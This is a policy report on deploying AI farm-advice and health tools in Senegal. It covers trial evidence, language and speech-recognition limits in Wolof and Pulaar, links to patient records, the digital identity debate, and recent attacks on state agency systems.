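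The research company 60 Decibels interviewed 450 FarmerChat users in Kenya for its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). Seven in ten said they had applied the service's advice in the past 30 days, and 99 percent called the advice trustworthy. Trust that high is not entirely reassuring, because users shouldn't believe nearly everything from a service that makes mistakes. The study had no comparison group, and its sample probably favored satisfied users, since people who dislike an app tend to stop using it.

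PxD uses PaddyAI to help its agronomists write many versions of a message for ordinary voice and text services. A 2025 pilot reached 57,592 coffee farmers in the Indian state of Karnataka, but its effect on their harvests is unknown.

Randomised trials of chat-based advisers have started, but none was known to have reported results for yields or incomes by early December 2026. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a two-season trial of FarmerChat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. The trial ends in March 2027. Its main outcomes are farmers' knowledge, practices, ability to make decisions and use of advice, while productivity and income are secondary.

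An Ethiopian trial in 317 villages, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, has productivity as a main outcome, but farmers will be using the app until December 2027. In *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026) plan to work with 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages in northern Nigeria to test whether farmers make better decisions when an AI adviser explains how much the return on fertiliser can vary.

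### Why farm trials are slow and noisy

A clinic sees patients every day, but a farmer without irrigation may harvest only once or twice a year. If an advice app fails in the planting month, researchers have to wait for the next season to test it again.

Yields also vary widely between farms, and neighbours share the same rain, pests and soil. A one-season trial in one district, even with ten thousand farmers, tests the advice under only one year of that district's weather, and the result could be different in another year or place. In the Odisha trial, the gains in the first year were largest where too much rain fell. In the second year, the service reduced severe crop losses where too little rain fell, but made almost no difference where rivers flooded.

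The sample-size method used above for clinics can also show roughly how large a trial of farm advice must be. The estimate here assumes that the standard deviation of yields is half the average yield, and that the correlation between farmers in the same village is 0.2. A trial with 300 villages with an app and 300 without, and five farmers in each, could reliably detect a 7 percent rise in yield in one season. This is roughly the design of the Kenyan trial. A trial of this size would probably miss a rise of 1.74 percent, as in Odisha. Detecting that would take about 15 times as many villages, though fewer if yields were also measured before the trial and over several seasons.

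Testing whether advice raises income is even harder, because prices and costs vary as well as harvests. As with clinics, it is better to assign the advice to whole villages than to individual farmers, because farmers pass it on to their neighbours.

### Senegal's crops and existing services

Senegalese farmers grow mainly groundnuts, millet, sorghum, maize and rice. Most depend on a single rainy season from about June to October, although farmers in the Senegal River valley can irrigate their rice. The national extension agency, ANCAR, sends advisers to farmers, and the weather agency, ANACIM, issues seasonal forecasts.

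By August 2015, those forecasts went out through 82 rural radio stations and by text message, potentially reaching 7.4 million people, according to CCAFS's *The impact of climate information services in Senegal*. CCAFS was an international research programme on climate and farming that worked with ANACIM. Farmers in its project areas commonly responded by changing their sowing date or crop variety. In some districts, local working groups of forecasters, farm advisers and others turn the forecasts into advice.

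Evaluations of these services report large benefits. Brian Chiputwa, an impact researcher, and colleagues found that farmers with access to a working group increased the value of their crops by 10 to 25 percent when they used the forecasts. CCAFS (2019) reports the same range as a rise in income, but crop value, unlike income, doesn't subtract the cost of growing the crop. Another evaluation, *Accessing and using seasonal forecasts through digital platforms has improved the livelihood*, reports that the forecasts led to 22 percent more millet, 19 percent more rice and 15 percent more profit. Men's profits rose by 23 percent, or $56, and women's by 5 percent, or $11.

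These gains are several times the average in the international studies, so they should be treated with some caution. The forecasts go out nationwide, and farmers choose whether to use them. Those who do may also have better land, more money or more contact with advisers, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for these differences.

Randomised trials can also produce estimates that are hard to believe. *Impact of digital platforms for disseminating climate information services on rice yield* (Diallo, Suh and Dossou-Yovo, 2025) reports on a trial in three regions of neighbouring Mali in which climate information sent by WhatsApp raised rice yields by 1,600 kilograms per hectare. That is about two thirds of the average rice yield in Odisha. A gain of this size from information alone needs confirmation before Senegal plans around it.

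The state's main plan for raising farm output is the AgriConnect compact, which the government and the World Bank launched in February 2026. It covers grains, horticulture and livestock, and combines investment in infrastructure and services with policy changes and private money. By 2029, it aims to create 800,000 formal jobs and 100 community farming cooperatives, and to raise domestic cereal production from 48 to 78 percent of the country's needs.

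Advice could provide only a small part of the increase needed to meet the cereal target. If every grain farmer in Senegal got the 6 percent average gain that Beach and colleagues found, and demand stayed the same, the share would rise from 48 to about 51 percent. The remaining 27 percentage points would have to come from irrigation, machinery, seed, fertiliser or more land.

The launch announcement doesn't mention AI. But the Gates Foundation was one of the partners consulted on the compact, and the cooperatives would be a natural way for a farm-advice service to reach its users.

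### What a Senegalese trial would have to measure

The useful comparison in Senegal is between an AI adviser and the radio and text services that farmers already have. The hub could choose villages by lottery to get the adviser on top of those services, and collect four kinds of data:

- **Use:** records from the service itself, showing who called, how often and about what.
- **Practice:** sowing dates that field staff check on the spot, and purchases of seed and fertiliser from shop records.
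- **Yield:** samples that field staff cut and weigh from randomly chosen plots, with the planted area measured afresh each season.
- **Income:** sales plus the value of what the family eats, minus the cost of inputs and hired labour.

The hub should report results for women separately, because women gained little from the forecasts. It should also record how often the adviser was wrong and what farmers lost when they followed bad advice.

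A trial of farm advice on rain-fed crops needs at least two rainy seasons, and three would be much better. The hub launched as the 2026 rains were ending, so the first season it could use is 2027, and a three-season trial would produce results in early 2030. If the hub's funding lasts three years from the launch, it will run out in October 2029, around the third harvest. A trial on irrigated rice could finish sooner because rice can be harvested twice a year, but the results would be weak evidence about millet.

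The hub could drop a service after the first season, rather than waiting until 2030, if few farmers used it or changed anything in their fields. Such a service is very unlikely to have raised harvests.

### Is information what farmers lack?

A common objection to farm-advice apps is that farmers already know much of what to do but lack the credit, fertiliser or water to do it, and an app can't fix that. Good evidence supports this. In the Kenya and Bihar survey, half of the farmers who had not applied the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies. In Clarke's interview, Paulin Basinga says that women's yields across Africa are roughly 30 percent lower than men's because of unequal access to land, finance and inputs.

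Vota (2026) argues in *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?* that digital services raise incomes mainly when they give farmers a second buyer. When researchers told potato farmers in West Bengal the wholesale price, the price the farmers received didn't change on average, because they still had to sell to the same village middlemen. In Karnataka, an online market that let outside traders bid raised rice prices by 5 percent. It didn't change prices for cotton and two kinds of pulses, partly because a few traders dominated those markets.

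Information is cheap to provide. PxD puts its average cost at $0.58 per user per year, and India's monsoon forecasts cost less than three cents per farmer, including development. At PxD's average, a service for 500,000 Senegalese farmers would cost $290,000 a year. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that text messages like theirs could return $46 for every dollar spent at large scale, but the estimate relies on agronomists' yield figures rather than measured harvests.

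The reply is right about value for money, but a high return on a few cents is still a small sum. The Innovation Commission puts the average gain in profit in Odisha at $4.50 to $13 per farmer, which is worth having but won't lift a family out of poverty. Spoken AI conversations will also cost more than text messages, and farmers are unlikely to cover the difference. In Nigeria, *Try before you buy* found that farmers would pay about $1 to $2 a year for tailored advice. Two years of free advice made them willing to pay more, but still not enough to cover its cost.

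So advice is worth providing when it is cheap, but the promise of higher yields doesn't justify taking money from irrigation or credit to fund it. Advice and credit may also work better together, since a fertiliser loan is more useful to a farmer who knows which fertiliser the soil needs. J-PAL's pilot in Kenya, *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*, is preparation for a larger trial that will compare AI advice alone with advice plus digital coordination between farmers and the local entrepreneurs who serve them. Senegal could add a group of villages that gets both the adviser and credit for inputs, perhaps through the AgriConnect cooperatives. If only that group harvests more, the ministry will know that the adviser isn't worth expanding without the credit.

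## Making tools work in Senegal's languages and on weak connections

Fewer than four in ten people in Senegal aged ten or over can read French, the language of administration and, until recently, of nearly all schools. Most farmers and patients won't be able to use an AI tool built for French readers, though it may work well for nurses. The hub has to know who will use a tool before it can decide which languages the tool needs, whether people will speak or type, and how much of it has to work offline.

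### Who speaks and reads which language

*La langue française dans le monde* (2026), by the International Organisation of La Francophonie (OIF), counts 28 percent of Senegal's 18.9 million people as French speakers. A newer method that includes children from age six gives 45 percent. OIF writes that the newer method's main advantage is that it gives the French-speaking world more geopolitical weight, so the lower figure is the better guide for tool designers.

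Among people aged ten and over, 62.9 percent are literate in some language and 37.5 percent in French. About 37 percent can't read, and another 25 percent can read another language but not French. Some in this second group learned through Quranic schools to read Ajami, an Arabic-based script for Wolof, Pulaar and other languages.

More than 80 percent of the population speak Wolof as a first or second language, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026). Pulaar, Serer and Mandinka each have more than a million speakers. Pulaar is spoken most in Fouta Toro, in the north, and Serer between the coast south of Dakar and the Gambian border. A tool that works only in Wolof could leave out up to 3.8 million people, many of them in farming areas the hub wants to reach.

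Written Wolof reaches far fewer people than spoken Wolof. The state has an official spelling, but few people follow it, and whole generations went to school only in French. People also write "ñaar", the official spelling of "two", as "niar" or "gnar". Bilingual teaching now covers 7,325 of the country's 11,181 primary schools, which should help, but it will be some years before those pupils are running farms.

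### Phones, signal and prices

In a report for GSMA, Adopo, Harrison-Harvey and colleagues (2025) estimate that 4G networks cover 97 percent of Senegal's population and just over 90 percent of people in rural areas. But only 8.2 million people, or about 43 percent, use mobile internet.

That share understates how many adults are online. Of the 9.9 million people who have coverage but don't use it, only 1.9 million are adults. If nearly all users are adults, about four adults in five are online. But SenePlus' *Le Sénégal des deux vitesses* puts internet access at 71 percent of households in urban Dakar and only 31 percent in rural areas. GSMA's estimate also rests partly on modelling, and mobile internet use is only a rough stand-in for smartphone ownership because people share phones. The hub should therefore count working smartphones in its target villages and health posts before it commits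 to an app.

Connections in the weakest areas may improve during the hub's first years. A state programme aims to upgrade 1,058 villages from 2G, which is too slow for most apps, to 4G, and to connect 492 places that have no service. Its completion date is 2028 or 2029, depending on the document. A health post covered by the programme could start with ordinary phone calls and move to an app later.

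The main price barrier is the handset. The cheapest internet-enabled phone costs about $31, which is 19 percent of average monthly GDP per person and 42 percent for the poorest two fifths of the population. Data costs about $1.63 per gigabyte, half the average for sub-Saharan Africa. If a one-minute voice note uses 0.2 megabytes, a thousand of them cost 33 cents. People who buy data in tiny bundles pay more, but a farmer who already has a smartphone can probably afford to ask an adviser a question.

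### Why models do worse in languages with little text

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. That collection may contain a common French word millions of times, in all sorts of sentences, and a Wolof word perhaps a few hundred times. It may also include thousands of discussions of malaria treatment in English and none in Wolof. Some of what the model learns in one language carries over to others, but not all of it.

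Wolof text for training models is very scarce. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Orange, the telecoms company that is the largest shareholder in Senegal's main mobile operator, found 13 million tokens (words and word fragments) of raw Wolof text. Large models train on trillions of tokens. The researchers judged 13 million too few for training on raw text, and relied mostly on text translated into Wolof by Google Translate.

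Researchers have also studied these languages less, so errors can go unnoticed. A survey of more than 1,900 papers on African languages, cited by Mbaye and colleagues, found only 32 on Wolof and almost none on Serer.

Senegalese groups have done much of the existing work. GalsenAI, a community of Senegalese AI developers, and its pan-African counterpart Masakhane have led efforts to collect open data. Kallaama, a set of transcribed recordings about farming, covers Wolof, Pulaar and Serer, so it is an obvious starting point for a tool that advises farmers. There is little other data for Serer. The inventory by Mbaye and colleagues lists two speech collections and no text corpus for the language.

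### Speech recognition and its error rate

A voice service first has to turn speech into text. The usual measure of how well it does this is the **word error rate**:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a nurse says "do not give the child two tablets today" and the software writes "do give the child ten tablets today". It has dropped one of the eight words and replaced another, so the rate is 2 ÷ 8, or 25 percent. The rate would also be 25 percent for "do not give child two tablet today", which is clumsy but keeps the nurse's meaning, whereas the first transcript could lead to an overdose.

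The rate can exceed 100 percent, because software sometimes adds words that nobody said. It also counts unofficial spellings as errors, as *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) points out for two Cameroonian varieties that have no standard spelling. If the reference text has "ñaar" and the software writes "niar", the word counts as an error even though the software recognized it correctly. Researchers therefore often also report a character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words.

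Several recent studies report results for Senegal's languages. The survey by Mbaye and colleagues includes results for widely available systems in Wolof. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) tested how much a model improves with more hours of recorded Wolof. *WolBanking77* (2025) covers spoken banking requests and drew on translators from Dakar's centre for applied linguistics. *WAXAL* (2026) has results for Fula, the language that includes Pulaar.

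| Speech | System | Error rate with little or no extra training | With more training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | Scribe (ElevenLabs) | 41% | – | Mbaye and colleagues |
| Wolof | Gemini Flash 2 (Google) | 48% | – | Mbaye and colleagues |
| Wolof | Whisper (OpenAI) | 97% | – | Mbaye and colleagues |
| Wolof | XLS-R (Meta) | 86% | 20% | *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* |
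| Wolof, banking only | Three open models | – | 0.6–4.6% | *WolBanking77* |
| Fula | Whisper (OpenAI) | 90% | 54% | *WAXAL* |
| Fula | MMS (Meta) | 49% | 50% | *WAXAL* |
| Fula | Gemma-3n (Google) | 87% | 72% | *WAXAL* |

The tests used different recordings, so only the large differences between rows mean much. Training on local recordings turned an almost useless Wolof system into one that gets about four words in five right. Systems for well-resourced languages usually have error rates of 5 to 15 percent, according to *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026). The best system in that study got nearly half the words wrong in Bambara, a close relative of Mandinka.

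Four hours of recordings were enough for banking, probably because the subject is narrow and people ask for the same few things in similar words. A service that only books vaccination appointments might do nearly as well, but one that takes any question about a sick child won't.

Word error rates make speech recognition in Fula look worse than it is. *WaxalNet* (2026) tested trained models on spontaneous Fula speech and found that they got between 9.5 and 15.8 percent of characters wrong, so many of the wrong words are near misses. But Pulaar has many noun classes and changes the first consonant of some words, so one wrong letter can be a real mistake. Fula is also spoken across West and Central Africa, and a model trained on speakers from elsewhere may be less accurate for people from Fouta Toro. In one comparison in *WAXAL*, the error rate was 44 percent when training and test recordings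 came from the same collection and 58 percent when they came from different ones.

Mixed speech is also a problem because many speech recognition systems start by identifying a single language, while people in Dakar constantly put French words into Wolof sentences. *CamSpokenNLI* includes recordings of Camfranglais, a Cameroonian mix built largely on French. When the software had to identify the language itself, error rates ranged from 65 to 90 percent, and some transcripts were in a different script.

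### Translation and health questions

Translation into Wolof is better than one might expect from the speech figures. For a study by Lecorvé and colleagues, two native speakers rated 50 sentences translated by Google Translate. The average scores were 4.59 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof.

An average of 4.59 can hide serious errors, though. It could mean that many of the sentences were slightly off, or that 45 were perfect and five had the meaning completely wrong. Only the first would be fine for a health tool. The test also used only written sentences translated into Wolof, while a patient's spoken question has to be translated from Wolof, starting from a faulty transcript.

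As of early December 2026, there was no known published test of language models on health questions in Wolof, Pulaar or Serer. The nearest evidence comes from Rwanda. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts, and compared the answers of five language models with those of local clinicians. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* reports that the two best models averaged about 4.5 out of 5 across 11 measures. These models scored slightly lower in Kinyarwanda, but still higher than the clinicians.

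That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a large commercial model directly, but it doesn't establish that one would work well in Wolof, which may have less training text. The questions also came from trained health workers, who know what information to include.

### The reported rise from 8 to 71 percent

People also cite a much larger gain from Rwanda, where training on Kinyarwanda reportedly raised a model's accuracy from 8 percent to 71 percent. No published study behind this claim had been found by early December 2026, so it is unclear which model was tested, on what task, and with how many questions.

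If the test had been multiple choice with four options, guessing would have scored about 25 percent, so a score of 8 percent would mean that the model wasn't answering in the right form. A small open model with almost no Kinyarwanda could well score that low on open questions, but the two large models in the Rwandan study clearly scored higher.

The figures could also measure speech recognition accuracy. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, Whisper's error rate in Kinyarwanda fell from 100 percent to 32 percent as the amount of training speech grew, or roughly a rise from 0 to 68 percent of words correct. That is very similar to the figures here, but the explanation is still a guess. If it is right, the 71 percent does not measure whether the medical advice was correct.

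Either way, a rise that large mostly reflects how bad the starting point was. A tool that gets 29 percent of health questions wrong is not ready for patients. The hub shouldn't use the figure to predict what training on Wolof would achieve until someone publishes the test.

### Translate, train or buy

A developer has three main ways to build a tool that answers in Wolof.

**One option is to translate into French and back.** The Kenyan bean farmer's question went through English in the same way. *Unleashing the Benefits of Large Language Models (LLMs) to Low-Resource Languages*, from the Gates Foundation, describes a similar design the foundation funded in Rwanda, which joins a Kinyarwanda translation model to GPT-4 to help community health workers address malnutrition. The model in the middle works in a language it handles well, the medical content can stay in French, and a supervisor can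 read the French text to see where an answer went wrong. But translation adds two steps at which a dose or a "not" can be lost.

**Lecorvé and colleagues trained open models on Wolof.** They started from Qwen3, a family of Chinese models that anyone can download, which did about as well in Wolof as random guessing. After the training, twelve Wolof speakers compared outputs from the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with those of four other models, without knowing which was which. The Wolof-trained model had a 57 percent chance of winning a comparison. Two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models had 64 and 67 percent, Oolel, an earlier open model for Wolof, had 48 percent, and the same Qwen3 model without Wolof training had 14 percent.

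An open model can run on a server in Senegal, and no supplier can withdraw it. But Orange has released its models only for non-commercial use, so a start-up that sells its service would need permission. The tests centred on customer service and included nothing specific to health. Training also made the model worse at requesting information from other software, which a farm-advice tool has to do to get a weather forecast. This was mostly because the model made requests when none was needed.

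**Using a large commercial model directly** takes the least work and probably gives the best answers. Google has since released stronger models than the ones in Orange's comparison, so the gap may have grown. The developer has to pay model fees, send questions to a foreign company and retest the tool whenever the supplier changes the model. A Wolof tool may still need a separate speech system, because the commercial ones get so many words wrong.

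For most first projects, I would start with a commercial model and compare the direct route with translation on the same few hundred questions, because that takes days rather than months. An open model makes more sense once a service has many users, or where the law requires the data to stay in the country.

The fever app could also take a simpler approach, because its users are nurses who read French. The mother describes the child's illness in Wolof or Pulaar, and the nurse types it in French, as nurses already do for their records. While translating, the nurse can clarify details, such as whether the mother means today or yesterday. The app may then need no Wolof except a short recorded message for the mother to take home.

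### Voice or text, cloud or phone

Farmers and patients need voice services because most of them can't read French and few read standard Wolof. Callers can't look back at a spoken answer, so if it includes a dose or a quantity of fertiliser, the service should repeat the amount and ask the caller to confirm it. It should also send the number by text message, since many people who can't read a sentence can read numerals.

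An ordinary phone call is the easiest channel to use with a basic phone or a weak connection, because it needs no data and the software runs on a server. In Nigeria, the health organisation PATH and the company Viamo are testing a toll-free line that lets rural health workers ask a language model about diagnosis and treatment (PATH, *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*, 2025). However, someone has to pay for the calls, and phone audio makes speech recognition harder. Voice notes on a messaging app are cheaper and can wait until the signal returns, so they suit a question about next week's sowing but not an emergency such as a child with convulsions.

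Running the whole tool on the phone would solve the signal problem, but the models small enough to fit are still weak. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Orange's smallest model scored 0.12 for understanding Wolof, compared with 0.33 for its 8-billion-parameter version and 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That larger Orange version needs about 16 gigabytes of memory in its standard form, far more than a $31 phone has. Gemma-3n, which Google designed for phones, still got 72 percent of Fula words wrong after training.

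A mixed design is more realistic for now. The phone can store the treatment guidelines, recorded advice in three or four languages and a list of danger signs, much as Kajou's planned chatbot keeps health information on a memory card. It sends only the harder questions to a server. When there is no connection, the tool should show that it is offline and give the stored advice.

### How failure shows

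The most dangerous failure is a wrong answer in excellent Wolof. In Orange's comparison, the trained model nearly matched Gemini on language quality but was further behind on correctness. A listener would hear equally good Wolof from both and have no reason to trust one less, so a tool's good Wolof is very little evidence that its advice is correct.

Negations in Wolof are easy for software to miss because they are often just an ending on the verb. "Lekk na" means that someone has eaten, and "lekkul" means that they haven't. If the software misses the ending, it will treat a child who is refusing food as one who is eating, and the tool may leave out a warning to go to hospital.

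A tool can misinterpret numbers even when the transcript is perfect. Wolof speakers usually count money in units of five francs, so a price of "téeméer", literally one hundred, means 500 CFA francs. A market advice tool that takes the word literally will be wrong by a factor of five.

Rural users who drop out are harder to notice, since people who give up don't complain. Suppose a service has 700 users in Dakar, 80 percent of whom return after the first week, and 300 in villages, 30 percent of whom return. The overall return rate would be 65 percent, which hides the low rate in villages. The hub should ask for every usage figure by region and language, and phone some of the people who stopped using the service.

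### A test to run before release

The following test would take a few weeks for each language. The numbers are suggestions.

1. **Collect 300 real questions.** Record them from the people who will use the tool, in the places where they will use it and on their own phones. Include women and men, older speakers and people who mix in French. At least 100 questions should contain a number and another 100 a negation.
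2. **Run each question through the whole tool.** Two health workers who speak the language listen to the question and the final answer, and mark the answer as correct, wrong but harmless, or dangerous. At four minutes each, this takes 40 hours of their time.
3. **Find the weak step.** Have a person translate the same questions into French and type them in. If the answers are good in French but bad in Wolof, the fault lies in the speech recognition or translation and not in the medical content.
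4. **Score the risky words separately.** *AfriVox-v2* (2026), a test of African speech recognition, reports one error rate for recordings that contain numbers and another for those that contain names. The hub can do the same for doses, medicines and negations.
5. **Change one word.** Record 50 pairs of questions that differ only in a negation or a number, and check that the answer changes when it should.
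6. **Break the connection.** Repeat 50 questions on a 2G or weak 3G signal, and cut some of them off halfway. Count how many people get a usable answer, and how long they wait.

For farm advice, agronomists would take the place of the health workers.

The hub should set the pass marks in advance and apply them to each language separately, so that good results in Wolof can't make up for bad ones in Pulaar. If the Pulaar version fails, the hub can release the Wolof version and offer Pulaar speakers recorded advice or a person to call in the meantime.

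Even if none of the 300 answers is dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of questions. At 10,000 questions a month, that would be up to 100 dangerous answers. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer, which is more than most start-ups can collect before release. The hub could instead have a health worker confirm every answer that contains a dose until the service has passed that number.

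## Connecting tools to public records and protecting personal data

A fever app that handles Wolof and French perfectly can still be underused in a health post if it isn't connected to the other records the nurse has to fill in. The nurse then has to enter each child's name, age and symptoms twice. If the extra entry takes two minutes, a pilot site with ten patients a day loses 20 minutes, but a busy post with forty loses 80. The nurse there will probably start saving the app for difficult cases, which is one way a tool ends up being used in only half of all visits.

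AI Consult avoids this problem because it is built into Penda's electronic record.

When tools aren't connected, services also lose track of people. If one clinic writes "Aminata Ba" and the next writes "Aminta Bah", the same girl ends up with two patient records, each with only part of her medical history. If the nurse then refers her to a larger clinic, the app's notes stay on the nurse's phone.

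### One child's visit

Suppose that Aminata, aged four, arrives at a rural health post after three days of fever. A fully connected app would exchange information with other systems at six points:

1. **Registration:** the app reads her patient number and age from the patient record, so the nurse doesn't have to type them.
2. **History:** it reads her weight, vaccinations, allergies and earlier illnesses. Without them, it has only what her mother remembers.
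3. **Advice:** the nurse enters her temperature and malaria test result. The app checks the stock register before it suggests a medicine, because advice to give a drug that ran out last week is useless.
4. **Treatment:** the app writes the diagnosis and prescription to the patient record, along with a note of whether the nurse followed its advice. The dispensary and the billing desk can use the same entry.
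5. **Referral:** Aminata gets worse, and the nurse sends her to a health centre with a doctor. The app sends a summary ahead, and the doctor's findings come back to the nurse.
6. **Reporting:** the malaria case goes into the monthly totals that the health ministry collects in DHIS2, a widely used open-source system for health statistics.

The app doesn't need all six connections at launch. Reading the patient record and writing the diagnosis back would save most of the typing. The referral link should probably come next, because a sick child may arrive at the health centre with a mother who can't read the nurse's letter.

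However, connecting records creates a new danger that the software will match them incorrectly. It might fail to recognise Aminata, leaving the nurse without her history for one visit. It might also confuse her with another girl of the same name, in which case the nurse would see the wrong history and may never learn that Aminata is allergic to penicillin. When two files look similar, the app should therefore show both to the nurse and never merge them on its own.

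### How far the national patient record has got

Senegal's main system for storing individual medical histories is the Dossier Patient Informatisé (DPI), the national electronic patient record. Diémé (2026), in *Digitalisation des services de santé*, reports the health ministry's figures for 30 November 2026:

| What the DPI contained | Number | Per 100 registered patients |
|---|---|---|
| Registered patients | 834,810 | 100 |
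| Medical services and prescriptions | 310,074 | 37 |
| Billed items | 2,831,945 | 339 |
| Digital appointments | 27,877 | 3 |

The DPI is in use, but it covers only about 4 percent of the population, and less if some patients have two files. So far, it seems to work better as a billing system than as a medical history. It contains nine times as many billed items as medical entries. Part of that gap is normal, because one visit can produce separate charges for the consultation, a test and a medicine. But with only 37 medical entries per 100 patients, most files have no medical entry.

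An AI tool connected to the DPI would therefore often get only a name and a few payment records. The hub could help by choosing tools that add to the record. If the fever app saved one good diagnosis from each visit to the DPI, the next tool could use that information.

The ministry's figures don't show how many health posts, as opposed to hospitals, use the DPI. The hub needs that number before it promises a connected app to rural nurses.

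### Which public systems were working by late 2026

Announcements about Senegal's digital services warrant some caution. Gouvernement du Sénégal's *New Deal Technologique Horizon 2034* puts the completion rate of the previous digital strategy, which ran from 2016 to 2025, at 19 percent. The state carried out 12 percent of the 69 planned projects and 36 percent of the 28 reforms. The document attributes this partly to weak coordination and separate systems that barely exchange data.

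The new strategy's remedy is digital public infrastructure, which the Gates Foundation supports through its grant to SENUM. The strategy promises that citizens will have to give the administration a piece of information only once. Several parts of this infrastructure were in use by late 2026:

- **Civil registry software.** The civil registry agency, ANEC, had installed it in 77 percent of 629 centres by mid-November, according to allAfrica's *Sénégal: État civil* (2026). About 145 centres still lacked it, and ANEC planned to start on the consulates in early 2027.
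- **Biometric identity cards.** The state has issued these since 2016, when a Senegalese law introduced the biometric card of ECOWAS, the West African bloc. The Directorate of File Automation (DAF), which manages the cards, began renewing the expiring ones in September 2026.
- **Online services.** Quenum (2026), in *Senegal Moves New Technological Deal Into Operational Phase*, describes the March launch of the e-Senegal portal and of SenTrésor, which takes payments for taxes and fees.

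The digital identity for every citizen was still a plan. In September, Seyni Malan Fati, an adviser at the economy and finance ministry, said that the institutions still had to define the identity and how people would use it. He also asked the government for a legal framework, allAfrica's *Sénégal: Identité numérique* (2026) reports. On 29 September, the National Assembly sent the bill for the next generation of identity cards back to committee, according to Ndiaye's *Assemblée nationale* (2026).

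The status of data exchange is less clear. An exchange platform lets one public system check a specific fact in another without copying its database. For example, the DPI could check whether a birth certificate number is valid in the civil registry. The platform would confirm that the DPI has permission, forward the request, return a yes or no, and log the request.

Quenum writes that the services launched in March rely on a national platform of this kind. But six months later, the most important link for identity, between the civil registry and public identification systems, was still not settled. *Protection des données* (Bassene, 2026) reports that the DAF and the data protection commission had worked out two options for the connection and were waiting for the authorities to choose. Zack Diop, who runs the state-owned computing company Synapsys, blames governance rather than technology,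 saying each institution "is a little bit master of its own system". There is no sign yet that the platform carries medical data.

The sovereign cloud was also still in development in the spring, according to Quenum, along with investment in data centres at Diamniadio, near Dakar, and at a second site. The cloud is meant to store sensitive public data inside the country. SENUM does have a data centre, and the digital minister told the Assembly in August that it would store the civil registry's data.

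A health tool that needs the DPI could therefore start in the places that have it. It is too early to set a launch date for any tool that depends on the universal identity or the sovereign cloud.

### The dispute over digital identity

Supporters of a digital identity want every person to have one reliable way to prove who they are to any public service. If Aminata's family moved from Kaolack to Dakar, a clinic there could find her existing record, and clinics would create fewer duplicates. Fati adds that the state could check that subsidies reach the intended recipients. A farmer could then claim fertiliser support without taking a day off to bring the same papers to another office.

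One objection is that people without papers may lose services they have now. If a health post required proof of identity and 5 percent of patients had none, a nurse who sees forty patients a day would turn two away. Those two would likely be among the poorest. Rural people and women already suffer most from unequal access to digital services in Senegal, according to Meyerhoff in *Goin' Digital*, a project summary by the German development agency GIZ.

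Using a single number for each person in every database also raises worries about surveillance, because it makes it easy to link someone's medical file to their payments or police record. A person who fears this may avoid an HIV test. Diop favours connecting systems but agrees that some data should be kept apart, such as demographic and financial data.

The DAF also manages the electoral roll, so identity is politically sensitive. Abdoulaye Tall, chair of the Assembly's law committee, argued for sending the card bill back. *Projet de loi sur la carte d’identité biométrique CEDEAO* (Mansaly, 2026) links the decision to the electoral stakes and to control over the data.

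Both sides have a good case, but the AI tools Senegal is likely to deploy first don't need the dispute settled. The fever app has to identify Aminata as a returning patient, which it can do without establishing whether she is a citizen. A patient number printed on her health booklet would be enough, and the clinic could link it to a national identity later if her family wanted, for instance to claim insurance. A subsidy programme has a stronger need for a national identity because it has to stop people from claiming twice.

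The hub could adopt a rule that no tool it supports may require an identity card for care. This would avoid most of the exclusion but create some duplicate files.

### Attacks on state systems

Security is the strongest argument for caution, because several central agencies have suffered attacks. Idy Demba Thiam counts four major incidents between October 2025 and May 2026, at the tax authority, the DAF, the Treasury and SENUM, in an allAfrica opinion piece, *Sénégal: Plaidoyer pour une doctrine sénégalaise de cyber résilience* (2026). According to Bassene, in *Cyberattaques*, the colonel in charge of national cybersecurity confirmed the attacks on the tax authority, the DAF and the Treasury and said that Senegal had never paid a ransom.

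The attack on the DAF is the best documented. Greig, in *Senegal confirms breach of national ID card department after ransomware claims*, reports that the attack forced the agency to suspend operations in early 2026. A group calling itself Green Blood Group said it had stolen citizens' records, biometric data and immigration documents. It released samples and an email dated 20 January from a manager at IRIS Corporation, the Malaysian company that makes the cards. The manager warned Senegalese officials that hackers had entered two DAF servers the day before and stolen data used to personalise cards from one of them.

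A senior police official responded that the integrity of citizens' data "remains intact". That could be true even if the hackers copied everything, since copying a file doesn't change it. In September the DAF's director, Ibrahima Dieng, went further and said that the attack had not compromised people's data, according to *Cyberattaque à la DAF*. No independent findings were known by early December. The intrusion is established, but the theft of data is only likely. The best evidence of theft is the email, although it reached the public through the hackers.

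The reported size of the theft also varies by a factor of a thousand. Greig gives 139 gigabytes, while Biometric Update's *Senegal data breach disrupts national ID issuance* gives about 139 terabytes. Divided among Senegal's 19.5 million people, the smaller figure is 7 kilobytes each, enough for a name and address but not for a good photograph and a set of fingerprints. The larger figure is 7 megabytes each, which could hold both. If the smaller figure is right, the group can't have taken complete biometric files for the whole population, though it could have taken them for some people.

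The reported breach at SENUM would matter most to the hub, because SENUM stores data for other parts of the state, but the evidence for it is weaker. Seneweb's *After the Daf* (2026) relays a claim by the newspaper L'Observateur, and no official confirmation was known by early December. A later problem at the Court of Auditors may not have been an attack. The court called it a technical incident that affected its information system on 15 June 2026, according to *La Cour des comptes signale un incident technique* (Ndongo, 2026).

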